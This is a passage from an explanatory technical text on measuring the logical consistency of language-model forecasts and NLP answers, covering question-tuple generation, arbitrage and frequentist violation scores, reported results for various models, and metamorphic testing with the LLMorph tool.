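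Questions from every source go through the quality filter, where GPT-4o checks that the title and body fit together, the resolution criteria are precise and the question is about real events. The researchers refined their prompts by filling in feedback forms on sample questions. For example, one question about facial recognition in the UK could be resolved by reports from three major news organisations, "e.g." the BBC, and the reviewer replaced this open-ended description with a fixed list of six organisations.

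Some flaws still got through. The question about India's harvest first describes a successful season as one with yields at or above the five-year average, then defines success as production at least 5% above it. A harvest 2% above average meets only the first definition. If a paraphrase kept only one of these definitions, the two questions would have different answers. The variant about Pakistan has the same flaw because GPT-4o copied the structure.

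### Ten relations

GPT-4o next turns the base questions into tuples. In the table, f is the probability the forecaster gives, and the names come from Paleka and colleagues.

| Relation | Questions in the tuple | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | f(A) + f(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, with the same meaning | f(A) = f(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, which must be true if A is | f(A) ≤ f(B) |
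| And | A; B; A and B | max(f(A) + f(B) − 1, 0) ≤ f(A and B) ≤ min(f(A), f(B)) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | max(f(A), f(B)) ≤ f(A or B) ≤ min(1, f(A) + f(B)) |
| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | f(A) + f(B) = f(A or B) + f(A and B) |
| But | A; B but not A; A or B | f(A or B) = f(A) + f(B but not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | f(A) × f(B given A) = f(A and B) |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; A and B and C | f(A) × f(B given A) × f(C given A and B) = f(A and B and C) |
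| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | f(A) = f(A given B) × f(B) + f(A given not B) × (1 − f(B)) |

ExpEvidence, short for "expected evidence", is probably the least familiar check. In one example from the paper, A is the global space industry earning over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and B is the Democrats winning the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms. Suppose a forecaster gives B a 70% chance, and gives A a 20% chance if B happens and 10% if it doesn't. To be consistent, its forecast for A must be 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 17%. The midterms have since taken place, so one of the two conditional questions now rests on a condition that turned out to be false. Long-range tuples lose some of their value this way well before their final date.

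A combined question such as "Will A happen or will B happen?" sounds like a request to choose between A and B, so GPT-4o is prompted to write "Will either of the following occur: (a) … (b) …?" when there is any risk of confusion. The combined question also has to include every relevant detail from the bodies of both questions, because the forecaster doesn't see the originals.

A safer design would paste in the two original questions unchanged and state how to combine them. Paleka and colleagues decided against this, partly because models might treat such an unnatural format differently from an ordinary question. Their approach produces more natural questions but creates more opportunities for mistakes. They noted that only the newest models of the time could write the combined criteria correctly.

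### Choosing which questions to combine

Most pairs of base questions are unrelated. The 242 platform questions alone can form 29,161 pairs, and few people would ask for the chance that SpaceX reaches a certain value given that Sri Lanka grows more rice. For each relation that needs several base questions, the program therefore takes 2,000 candidate combinations and asks a language model to suggest why someone might care about each one, then score its relevance from 0 to 10. For example, an election victory by Donald Trump combines well with strong economic growth but poorly with a new deadlift record. The program keeps the 200 highest-scoring combinations.

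Relevance scoring doesn't prevent false alarms, because an irrelevant combination is still logically valid. But the scoring probably makes the test harder. If A and B are unrelated, B is as likely with A as without it, so a forecaster can satisfy the Cond relation by multiplying their probabilities. If the questions are about an election and economic growth, the forecaster also has to judge how much one affects the other, and apply that judgment consistently across three separate conversations.

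### Checking the link with a second call

Another call to GPT-4o then checks each finished tuple and rejects it if the questions aren't linked as intended. In one worked example from the prompt for the Consequence relation, A is that at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and B is that Asia will have at least three billion residents. GPT-4o should reject this pair, because B follows from A only if the world's population, now about eight billion, doesn't fall below six billion.

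The prompt also excludes some links that are valid but useless. B should not just reword A, since that tuple belongs under Paraphrase, or be a vaguer version of A, since it would then be unclear exactly what would make B true. A good consequence has looser criteria that are still precise. For instance, if an epidemic requires 15 infections per 100,000 people in one question and 10 in the other, the first implies the second.

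One of the examples marked as valid is questionable. It states that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet, but an office network can deliver internal email without an outside connection. The same prompt includes an instruction to reject links that need additional assumptions. A model that learns from this example might accept other links that are nearly always true, but a test that treats every violation as an error needs links that are always true.

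### A pair that can both resolve "No"

Default rules are an easy place to make a mistake. One of the synthetic questions in the paper is "Will Russia launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030?" Its body says that the question resolves "No" if the public evidence is unclear, unless an official body confirms the mission's success. This is a reasonable rule for a single question. But suppose that the model writing the denial, "Will Russia fail to launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030?", copies it unchanged:

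| What happens | Original | Denial with the copied default | Denial with the default reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials confirm a successful mission | Yes | No | No |
| There is clearly no successful mission | No | Yes | Yes |
| The evidence is unclear | No | No | Yes |

With the copied default, both questions resolve "No" in the third case, so their correct probabilities add up to less than one. A checker that focuses on the titles will miss the problem because they are exact opposites. The fix is to make the denial resolve "Yes" whenever the original resolves "No", whatever the reason.

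Moon landings are hard to hide, so the effect here would be small, but it would be much larger for a question about whether a country has secretly tested a nuclear weapon. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 10% chance to clear proof that it has, a 70% chance to clear proof that it hasn't, and a 20% chance to the evidence staying unclear. Its correct answers to the faulty pair are then 10% and 70%. These add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so the suite reports a large violation even though the forecaster made no mistake.

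The same fault can affect other relations that contain a negation. In the But relation, for example, suppose the evidence for A is unclear but B clearly happened. "A or B" resolves "Yes" and A resolves "No". If "B but not A" has inherited the wrong default, it also resolves "No", so the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 0.

### Two deadlines in one question

GPT-4o writes the text of a combined question, and ordinary code calculates its resolution date, usually the latest date among the base questions. The combined question can be resolved on that date, but some of the events in it may have earlier deadlines.

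One of the And tuples in the paper combines the questions of whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management and whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy. Both deadlines are January 1, 2028, so the combined question can use the same date. If Canada instead had until 2030, and the combined question asked whether both events would happen before January 1, 2030, the United States would have two extra years to pass its law, and the combined question would no longer match the original two.

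A forecaster might reasonably give the American law 20% by 2028 and 45% by 2030, and the Canadian policy 80% by 2030. If it treats the two as independent, it gives the combined question 0.45 × 0.80, or 36%. This is more than the 20% it gave the American law by 2028, so the forecaster appears to violate the And relation by 16 percentage points. The combined question should have given each event its own deadline.

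Faulty tuples can also hide real violations, and this mistake is harder to notice than creating false ones. If the combined question used 2028 for both events, its correct probability would be too low rather than too high, and a forecaster that overestimates conjunctions could pass a test it should fail.

Stored dates can also be wrong. The Moon question requires a mission before January 1, 2030, but its stored resolution date is December 31, 2030. The forecaster never sees that field, so the error is harmless by itself, but code that combines dates will pass on the extra year.

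### Fixed templates and ready-made links

A tester who doesn't want to rely on a language model for the logic can use templates. *PhantomWiki* (2025) takes this approach furthest. It generates a small world of invented people with relatives, friends and hobbies, and fills in patterns such as "Who is the <relation> of <name>?" For every question, the program also builds a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language, to compute the answer from the facts of that world. The links between questions are certain even when the questions are long, such as one about the nephew of the friend of a person whose hobby is birdwatching. But the questions all concern the same few kinds of facts, and forecasts about invented people have no practical use.

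Changing the threshold in a numerical forecasting question gives a new question with a known link to the old one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) start from questions in ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. One asks whether the film *Spider-Man: Beyond the Spider-Verse* will get a rating of 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They treat ratings of 95% or higher as one part of the range of possible ratings and ask about collections of related events. For example, a rating of at least 95% can't be more likely than one of at least 90%.

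The outcomes still have to cover every case. If the film is delayed and has no rating by the deadline, "95% or higher" and "below 95%" may both resolve "No", even though they look like exact opposites. The Moon example has the same fault, but here it wasn't caused by a language model.

Prediction markets sometimes list questions that are already linked, such as one for every candidate in an election. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handled the structure correctly in tests on markets like these, where outcomes exclude or contain one another. Such links should be fairly reliable because the exchange has a financial reason to get them right, but testers can only use links between questions that traders want to bet on.

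### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, such as "Paris – is in – France", and a program can turn these connections into questions. FactChecker, a tool described in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), takes facts from Wikidata, which has more than 100 million entries, and generates questions that require following one or more relations. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) proposes adding rules that derive new facts from the stored ones, then using metamorphic testing to compare a model's answers with the new facts.

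Building linked statements from a knowledge graph gives far more variety than using an invented world, but a graph contains errors and ambiguities that a logic program can't detect. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, built such statements from two graphs, WordNet and YAGO. For example, if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal. Some of the generated sentences were ungrammatical, others used words with two meanings, such as "bat", and others involved obscure entries or factual errors.

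A language model filtered these out, keeping between 915 and 1,468 of the 2,000 examples for each of five rules. The filter also removed clumsy or obscure sentences, so not all of the discarded examples had a broken link. The rule that a place can't be in two countries lost the most examples, possibly in part because place names are often ambiguous (there is a Paris in Texas).

Checking answers against the same graph can miss errors that come from the graph itself. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) planted false facts in the graphs behind three sets of questions. Checks that read the same graph missed the resulting wrong answers for 97.9% of the affected questions in one set, and 41.1% and 43.1% in the other two.

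Graphs of known facts are also of limited use for forecasting because they don't include future events, but they can supply the link between two forecasts. If a graph records that Toulouse is in France, a program can infer that if Toulouse wins a rugby tournament, a French club wins it. This inference holds whoever wins the tournament.

### Letting a model write freely

A language model can write linked questions on any subject, and recent models do this much more reliably than the 2024 pipeline might suggest. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave 1,587 ForecastBench questions to Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote denials, chains of ever broader events, and partitions (sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen). A language-model judge then checked the results.

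| Type of link | Written | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 1,581 | 1,580 | 0.1% |
| Chain | 1,587 | 1,562 | 1.6% |
| Partition | 404 | 369 | 8.7% |

Partitions are the riskiest, presumably because every possible outcome must fall into exactly one category. They also exposed the largest inconsistencies. GPT-5.1 with web search had an average squared error of 0.224 on partitions and 0.047 on denials, although some of this difference is expected because a partition adds up more forecasts. The low rejection rates do not appear to be the result of a lenient judge, since the researchers read 50 approved groups of each type and found no faulty ones.

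Generating linked questions is probably easier with ForecastBench than elsewhere, because many of its questions are about a single number from an economic or financial database. Mistakes are still possible, though. The opposite of "Will the share price rise?" is "Will it fall or stay the same?", and if the writer forgets "stay the same", the two questions don't cover every outcome.

A judge that reads the generator's reasoning might be persuaded by it and repeat its mistake. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) avoids this for factual questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes questions that follow from a known answer, and a separate solver answers them without seeing the explanation. If the solver gets a different answer, either the question or the solver is wrong. This test doesn't carry over directly to forecasts, because two good forecasters can disagree about a valid question. A solver could instead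 be asked how each question would resolve under a list of imagined outcomes, including unclear ones.

### When the same model writes, checks and answers

Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and check the tuples, then included it among the models they tested. Familiar wording may give GPT-4o an advantage, and a similar concern applies to the tests by Fluri and colleagues. GPT-4o may also miss its own mistakes when checking the tuples.

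If GPT-4o missed the default rule when it wrote the denial in the faulty pair about a secret nuclear test, it may miss the rule again as the checker and approve the pair. As the forecaster, it may then miss the rule a third time, answer 10% and 90%, and pass. If another model applies the rule correctly and answers 10% and 70%, the suite reports a violation and gives that model a worse score than GPT-4o.

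The quality filter could favour GPT-4o in a similar way, because it removes questions that GPT-4o rates as unclear but keeps those that only other models might rate as unclear.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the risk by having a Claude model write the questions and a GPT model answer them. This is better than using one model for both tasks, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and can misread a question in the same way. Templates avoid the problem for the logic, though Richardson and colleagues still needed a language model to filter their sentences. They filtered with a GPT model and tested models from three other families.

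A tester can measure the advantage by having two models write tuples from the same base questions and testing both models on both sets. Suppose the violation rates were as follows:

| | GPT answers | Claude answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT wrote the tuples | 20% | 26% |
| Claude wrote the tuples | 25% | 21% |

From the first row alone, a tester would conclude that GPT is clearly more consistent, and from the second alone, that Claude is. Averaged across both rows, the models are nearly tied at 22.5% and 23.5%. Each does about five percentage points better on its own tuples than on the other's. The experiment doesn't show whether this comes from familiar wording or from shared mistakes, but a person could read the tuples failed only by the model that didn't generate them and count the faulty ones.

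## Putting violations of different rules on one scale

The tester needs a score for how badly a model's answers to a tuple of linked questions conflict. For a claim and its denial, the obvious score is the gap between the sum of their probabilities and one. Paleka and colleagues point out that the same gap can be a small mistake or a large one. For example, a gap of 0.1 is small if a forecaster gives a claim 0.5 and its denial 0.6, but large if it gives them 0.89 and 0.01.

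Suppose the claim is that a dam will survive the winter. The first forecaster gives the chance of a collapse as 50% in one answer and 60% in the other, and few people would act differently at 60% than at 50%. The second forecaster gives it as 11% and 1%, and an insurer would charge eleven times as much at 11% as at 1%. In odds, the first forecaster's answers differ by a factor of 1.5 and the second's by a factor of about 12.

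Simple gaps also make rules hard to compare. Fluri and colleagues had this problem because they used separate formulas for different rules. Paleka and colleagues replaced these formulas with two measures that work for all ten of their rules. One is the money a bettor could win from the inconsistency, and the other is a number of standard deviations.

### A bettor who can't lose

We can treat each forecast as a price. If the forecaster gives A a 50% chance, a bettor can pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A happens, or sell one for the same price. When the prices are inconsistent, the bettor can combine bets to profit whatever happens, which economists call arbitrage.

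If the prices never moved, the bettor could repeat the bets forever, and even a tiny inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker, a dealer who always quotes a price but changes it as people trade. They use a logarithmic one. A bettor who moves the price of A from f to p ends up with

- ln p − ln f dollars if A happens
- ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) dollars if it doesn't

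where ln is the natural logarithm. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 18 cents if A happens and loses 22 cents if it doesn't. The severity of a tuple is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee in every possible world, meaning every combination of outcomes that the links between the questions permit.

Take two wordings of the same question, with forecasts a and b. The bettor moves both prices to the same p, because any remaining difference could be traded on for more profit. There are only two possible worlds, and the total profits are

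- 2 ln p − ln a − ln b if the event happens
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln(1 − b) if it doesn't

The first profit rises with p and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal:

p² / (ab) = (1 − p)² / ((1 − a)(1 − b))

Taking square roots and solving for p gives

p = √(ab) / (√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

The odds at this price are the geometric mean of the odds in the two forecasts. Putting p back into either profit gives the severity:

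V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

If a and b are equal, the bracket is 1 and the severity is 0. If they differ, the bracket is less than 1 and the severity is positive. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, the best price is 0.555 and the guaranteed profit is 0.095. Any other price between 0.529 and 0.576 guarantees a smaller profit.

Negation needs no new derivation. Selling the denial at a price of d is the same as buying the claim at 1 − d, so b becomes 1 − d:

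V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − d)) + √((1 − a)d))

The two pairs from the start now get different scores:

- 0.5 and 0.6: −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30) = −2 ln(0.9949) ≈ 0.010
- 0.89 and 0.01: −2 ln(√0.8811 + √0.0011) = −2 ln(0.9718) ≈ 0.057

The second pair is almost six times as severe as the first.

### Conditional questions and the other rules

Under the Cond rule, f(A) × f(B given A) must equal f(A and B). There are three possible worlds: A and B both happen, A happens without B, or A doesn't happen. In the third world, the bet on B given A is called off and nobody wins or loses money on it. Write m for the product on the left of the rule and c for the forecast on the right. Then the severity is

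V = −2 ln(√(mc) + √((1 − m)(1 − c)))

This is the paraphrase formula with the product m and the forecast c in place of the two wordings. For the forecaster that answers 50% to everything, m is 0.25 and c is 0.5, so the severity is 0.069. A forecaster that gave a claim 50% and its denial 75% would get the same score, so the tester can say that these two mistakes are equally bad even though they break different rules.

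For most of the other rules the algebra becomes unwieldy, so Paleka and colleagues use a program that trades in small steps. It starts from the forecaster's prices and adjusts them together so that the bettor's profit grows at the same rate in every possible world. When no such adjustment is left, the prices are consistent, and the bettor's total profit is the severity of the original violation.

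The program finds each step by building a matrix with a row for each world and a column for each question. For a question with price p, the entry is 1/p if the question resolves "Yes" in that world, −1/(1 − p) if it resolves "No", and 0 if the bet is cancelled. The program solves for the price changes that raise the profit equally in every world, and stops when the determinant of the matrix reaches zero. For two paraphrases, the determinant is zero exactly when the two prices are equal.

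### How much depends on the logarithm

The definition also works with other market makers, as long as they pay by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts. If the market maker pays by the Brier score instead of the logarithm, the same derivation gives a severity of (a − b)²/2 for paraphrases, and both example pairs score 0.005. The difference in their severity under the logarithmic rule therefore comes from the logarithm rather than from the use of betting.

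Other researchers use measures that give both pairs the same score. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the prices fixed but limit the bettor's total stake to one unit. By their formula, both pairs have a severity of 0.05, which is the bettor's guaranteed profit. They prove that the forecasts can all be made consistent by moving each one by at most this amount, and that no smaller limit would be enough. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, uses the straight-line distance to the nearest consistent forecasts, which is about 0.07 for both pairs.

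For rare disasters, the logarithmic measure seems clearly better, since people care about the difference between 1% and 11%. But its average can depend mostly on a few overconfident answers. Giving both a claim and its denial 100% has infinite severity, and giving both 99.9% has a severity of 5.5. One pair at 99.9% among 100 otherwise perfect ones would raise the average to 0.055. The measure by Andrews and Sarkar can't exceed 1.

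Their method also covers every relation in a set of questions at once. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The parts add up to 0.7833, so the combined probability is 0.0334 too high. A bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each of the three prices is guaranteed a profit of 0.011. An optimisation program finds the most profitable combination of bets, so nobody has to choose the rule in advance. However, adding questions can raise the score but never lower it, so results on different sets of questions aren't comparable.

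### Counting standard deviations

The second measure by Paleka and colleagues starts from an ideal forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world. To forecast an event, the forecaster runs the simulator n times and reports the fraction of runs in which the event happened. Even this forecaster is slightly inconsistent, because every fraction contains some random error.

If the true probability is p, the fraction has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is σ√(p(1 − p)) if σ stands for 1/√n. Suppose the forecaster uses separate runs for a claim and its denial, and reports a and d. Variances of independent errors add up, so the sum a + d has a standard deviation of about

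σ√(a(1 − a) + d(1 − d))

Strictly, the formula needs the true probabilities, but since nobody knows them, the forecasts stand in. A test at the 99% level rejects the pair if the gap is more than 2.58 of these standard deviations. Moving everything that depends on the forecasts to one side gives the score:

v = |a + d − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + d(1 − d) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are 0 or 1. The pair counts as a violation if v is above 2.58σ. Paleka and colleagues set σ to 0.05, which corresponds to 400 simulations, so the threshold is 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129.

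| Claim | Denial | Gap | Arbitrage score | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.14 |

The third pair is about as severe as the first, although its gap is less than half as large. As with negation, the score for each of the other rules is the difference between the two sides that should be equal, divided by the spread that the simulating forecaster would produce. For products such as f(A) × f(B given A), Paleka and colleagues keep only the largest error terms, which is accurate if σ is small.

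Paleka and colleagues chose the 0.05 tolerance rather than measuring it on the models they tested. A σ of 0.1 (100 simulations) would raise the threshold to 0.258. The first and third pairs would then pass, but the second would still fail.

Real models can be noisier or steadier than this. A σ of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points at a probability of 50%, and less at other probabilities. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of 4.1 points for a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4, over five runs on each of 50 questions. With that much normally distributed noise, a model with no underlying inconsistency would still have about one in nine of its negation pairs near 50% counted as violations. Andrews and Sarkar found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B was much steadier, giving the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time.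 For a model like that, gaps too large to be noise can still fall within a tolerance of 0.05.

### Why there has to be a threshold

Almost no set of forecasts is perfectly consistent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) took probability estimates from models' internal states and checked four inequalities on them with a tolerance of 0.00000001. No model satisfied all four in more than 0.206% of cases on any topic. When every model's violation rate is close to 100%, the rate can't distinguish good models from bad ones.

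With a looser threshold, the rate depends heavily on the exact value. Kotawala assembled forecasts for lists of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and found some inconsistency in 97.8% of them. Only 43.3% had a distance above 0.05, and 25.7% had one above 0.10. (Each outcome went to one of four models at random, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so these rates don't describe any single model.)

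Paleka and colleagues set the arbitrage threshold at 0.01, roughly the score for giving a claim a 50% chance and its denial 60%. This corresponds to giving the Democrats and the Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning. They acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold. They then chose the frequentist settings so that the two tests would give similar results in simple cases. However, a forecaster that gives a claim 50% and its denial 59.5% passes the arbitrage test but fails the frequentist one.

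### Adding up the scores

A common unit such as guaranteed profit lets the tester average across rules, because a cent of profit counts the same whether it comes from a negation or a conditional question. Without a common unit, someone has to decide how much each rule counts. Yuan and colleagues, who trained a model to make forecasts more consistent, used squared gaps to score negations and partitions, but unsquared gaps for chains of ever broader events. To combine the scores, they gave the chains a weight of 5 and the other two a weight of 1. These weights may well have been sensible for training, but different weights would give a different total.

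The common unit doesn't make the rules equally hard to satisfy. Three of the ten are inequalities, which a wide range of forecasts can satisfy. If A implies B, for example, any forecasts with f(A) ≤ f(B) score zero, so a forecaster that picks its numbers at random passes half the time.

If f(A) is higher than f(B), the severity is the same as for two paraphrases with those forecasts. The bettor bets against A and on B. Unlike with paraphrases, B can happen without A, but both bets win in that case, so it doesn't limit the guaranteed profit. The frequentist measure is also zero when f(A) is no higher than f(B), and otherwise treats the rule as an equality.

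An inequality misses errors in the permitted direction. If the right answers are 30% for A and 35% for B, a forecaster that says 5% and 90% gets a perfect score. Inequalities can still catch many violations. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

### o1-mini in 2024

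Paleka and colleagues published full violation rates for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that was among the best of its kind in late 2024. The model wrote out its reasoning before each forecast. For each rule, it answered 200 tuples based on questions from forecasting websites and 300 based on news articles. The table shows the share of tuples with violations above each threshold.

| Rule | Websites, arbitrage | Websites, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
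|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 61% | 52% | 56% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 61% | 53% | 56% |
| Consequence | 27% | 29% | 18% | 19% |
| AndOr | 65% | 71% | 57% | 67% |
| And | 24% | 27% | 23% | 24% |
| Or | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| But | 60% | 79% | 63% | 80% |
| Cond | 41% | 52% | 66% | 70% |
| CondCond | 30% | 45% | 54% | 71% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 69% | 45% | 63% |

More than half of the negation and paraphrase pairs were violations, even though these are the simplest rules in the suite. The average arbitrage score over all ten rules was 0.06 for both sets of questions. A forecaster that gives a claim 50% and its denial 73% would get the same score. GPT-4o both wrote and checked the tuples, so some of the violations must be false alarms from faulty tuples, but an implausible number would have to be faulty to explain rates this high.

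o1-mini violated the Or rule about twice as often as the And rule. One might suspect that Or is simply stricter, but for any two forecasts f(A) and f(B), the two rules permit ranges of exactly the same width. With forecasts of 30% and 40%, "A and B" can be anywhere from 0% to 30%, and "A or B" anywhere from 40% to 70%. The difference must therefore come from how o1-mini answered the questions, or from how GPT-4o wrote them.

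Some rates depend heavily on the choice of measure. For ExpEvidence on the website questions, the rate is 47% with one measure and 69% with the other. Conditional questions explain part of this difference, because the arbitrage score allows for the chance that a conditional bet is called off, which reduces the guaranteed profit, and the frequentist score doesn't. They can't explain the large difference on the But rule, which has no conditional questions.

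A high violation rate doesn't always go with a high average score. On the website questions, o1-mini violated Or less often than AndOr (48% against 65% on the arbitrage measure), but its average score was higher on Or (0.11 against 0.09) because its failures there were worse.

### Newer models

Results on newer models mostly use other units, so they don't show directly how o1-mini's violation rates would look today. One exception is *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes the training of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 forecasting questions written from news articles. It then uses the tuples about events up to 2028 by Paleka and colleagues, with both of their measures. The average arbitrage score fell from 0.031 to 0.026 with training, and the average frequentist score from 0.172 to 0.165. (The main text claims improvements of 44% and 19%, but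 the detailed results support only 15% and 4%.)

These averages combine opposite changes. The arbitrage score on the And rule fell from 0.016 to 0.004, but on negation it rose from 0.043 to 0.063. The training improved the model's forecasts but made its probabilities for a claim and its denial less consistent with each other. Both averages are well below o1-mini's 0.06, but the questions are different, so this doesn't mean that the small model is more consistent.

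Larger models still make big consistency errors on real forecasts. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from prediction markets and from economic and other databases. Their squared errors correspond to a typical gap (the root mean square) of 28 percentage points between 100% and the sum of the probabilities for a claim and its denial on the market questions, and 13 points on the database questions. For partitions, the gap was smaller on the market questions (35 points) than on the database questions (57 points).

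Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, the models received 60 days of past returns and gave probabilities for 14 linked events on the next trading day. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts consistent would therefore require moving each by at most about 0.2 percentage points, while making Mistral's consistent would require moving at least one forecast by about 20 points.

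GPT-OSS-120B's low score depended on the prompt. Irrelevant remarks from the user could raise its inconsistency tenfold, and "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the most harmful. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also made it less consistent. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all of the inconsistency.

The best recent models can be very consistent on self-contained problems. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, which also underlies the ExpEvidence rule. The models had to infer a hidden cause from short records, such as a fault inspection log. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other forecasts, and measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%. To keep extreme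 answers from dominating, Potash treated anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%.

GPT-6.1 Sol had an average gap of 0.08, or 1.5 percentage points in ordinary probabilities, and Claude Opus 5.5 had an average gap of 0.12, or 1.9 points. The least consistent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, averaged 0.37. If two paraphrases near 50% differed by 2 points, their arbitrage score would be 0.0004, far below the threshold of 0.01. The gaps were much larger on problems where the main claim combined several linked sub-claims and the records described probabilities only in words. On those problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.80 and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.64. Real-world forecasts are vaguer still, so they probably leave even more room for inconsistency.

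FutureSearch, which tests forecasting agents, reports a similarly small number for forecasts. It scored nine agents by how far their forecasts had to move to become consistent. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, had to move its forecasts by 0.96 points per question.

### Answers that aren't probabilities

Many consistency tests ask for a decision or a label instead of a probability, so there is no probability to bet against. The simplest measure for these tests is the flip rate, the share of tuples on which the answer changes when it shouldn't. If a model gets 200 pairs of paraphrased questions and answers 30 of them differently, the flip rate is 15%. The flip rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how strongly the model favored each answer. A judge that switches from narrowly preferring one essay to narrowly preferring the other counts the same as one that reverses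 a strong preference.

Asking each question many times lets the tester compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose an AI judge picks the first of two essays in 80% of runs with one prompt and in 50% with a paraphrase. A common measure of the difference between two such distributions is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across all possible answers. Here it is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

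The flip rate for the same judge would be 50%, since its answers to the two prompts differ in half of all pairs of runs. Much of that comes from random variation, because two runs of the first prompt would disagree 32% of the time.

The paraphrase formula extends to this case. With answer frequencies p1, p2, … under one wording and q1, q2, … under the other, the guaranteed profit is −2 ln(√(p1q1) + √(p2q2) + …), which is 0.105 for the judge. The formula works for any number of possible answers, but the profit becomes infinite if the two wordings never produce the same answer. This can easily happen by chance when the tester has only a few runs of each wording, so the total variation distance is usually safer.

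## A catalogue of 191 rewriting rules, and how many reported failures are real

A flip rate counts every changed answer as an error. But an answer can change because the rewritten question means something different, or be counted as changed because the program that compares the answers makes a mistake. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this happens. They ran 561,267 tests on three language models, read a sample of the reported failures by hand, and found that about 60% were real.

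### From 1,024 papers to 36 working rules

Cho and colleagues first collected the consistency relations that other researchers had used on language. They screened 1,024 papers, found 44 with explicitly stated relations, and extracted 191 relations covering 24 tasks. Most require the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a typo, a paraphrase or an irrelevant extra sentence. The next most common kind requires the answer to change, for example when the rewrite adds a "not".

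They built 36 of these relations into a tool called LLMorph and applied them to four tasks:

- answering a question from a passage
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither (called inference)
- scoring how positive or negative a text is (sentiment)
- naming the relation between two people or things in a text (relation extraction).

The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 2 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4. All three are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the ways a test can raise a false alarm are much less dated.

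### One test from start to finish

Each test begins with a source input, which LLMorph rewrites into a follow-up input. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, give an example with GPT-4o. The source says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asks which geological features glaciers form. The follow-up is the same text with some random extra spaces. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the source and "cirque" to the follow-up, which is a violation. (Glaciers do in fact carve cirques, but the prompt told the model to use only the passage, and the passage doesn't say so.)

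Fifteen of the 36 relations use ordinary code to make changes such as swapping letters or adding a random sentence at the end. Paraphrases and other complex rewrites need a language model, and Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2. They checked its rewrites only informally before the main experiment. Hermes 2 was also one of the models under test, so it may have had an advantage on text it had rewritten itself. GPT-4o's double role in the forecasting suite creates the same risk.

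LLMorph then compares the two answers. This is easy for inference, which has only three labels, and for sentiment, where two scores count as equal if they are within 0.1. For free-text answers, a small language model rates how similar the two are in meaning. They count as equivalent if the similarity is 0.8 or more, and as different if it is 0.4 or less. On this description, a pair that scores 0.6 is neither, so it would fail both a test that expects the same answer and one that expects a different answer.

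### Failure rates from 0% to 80%

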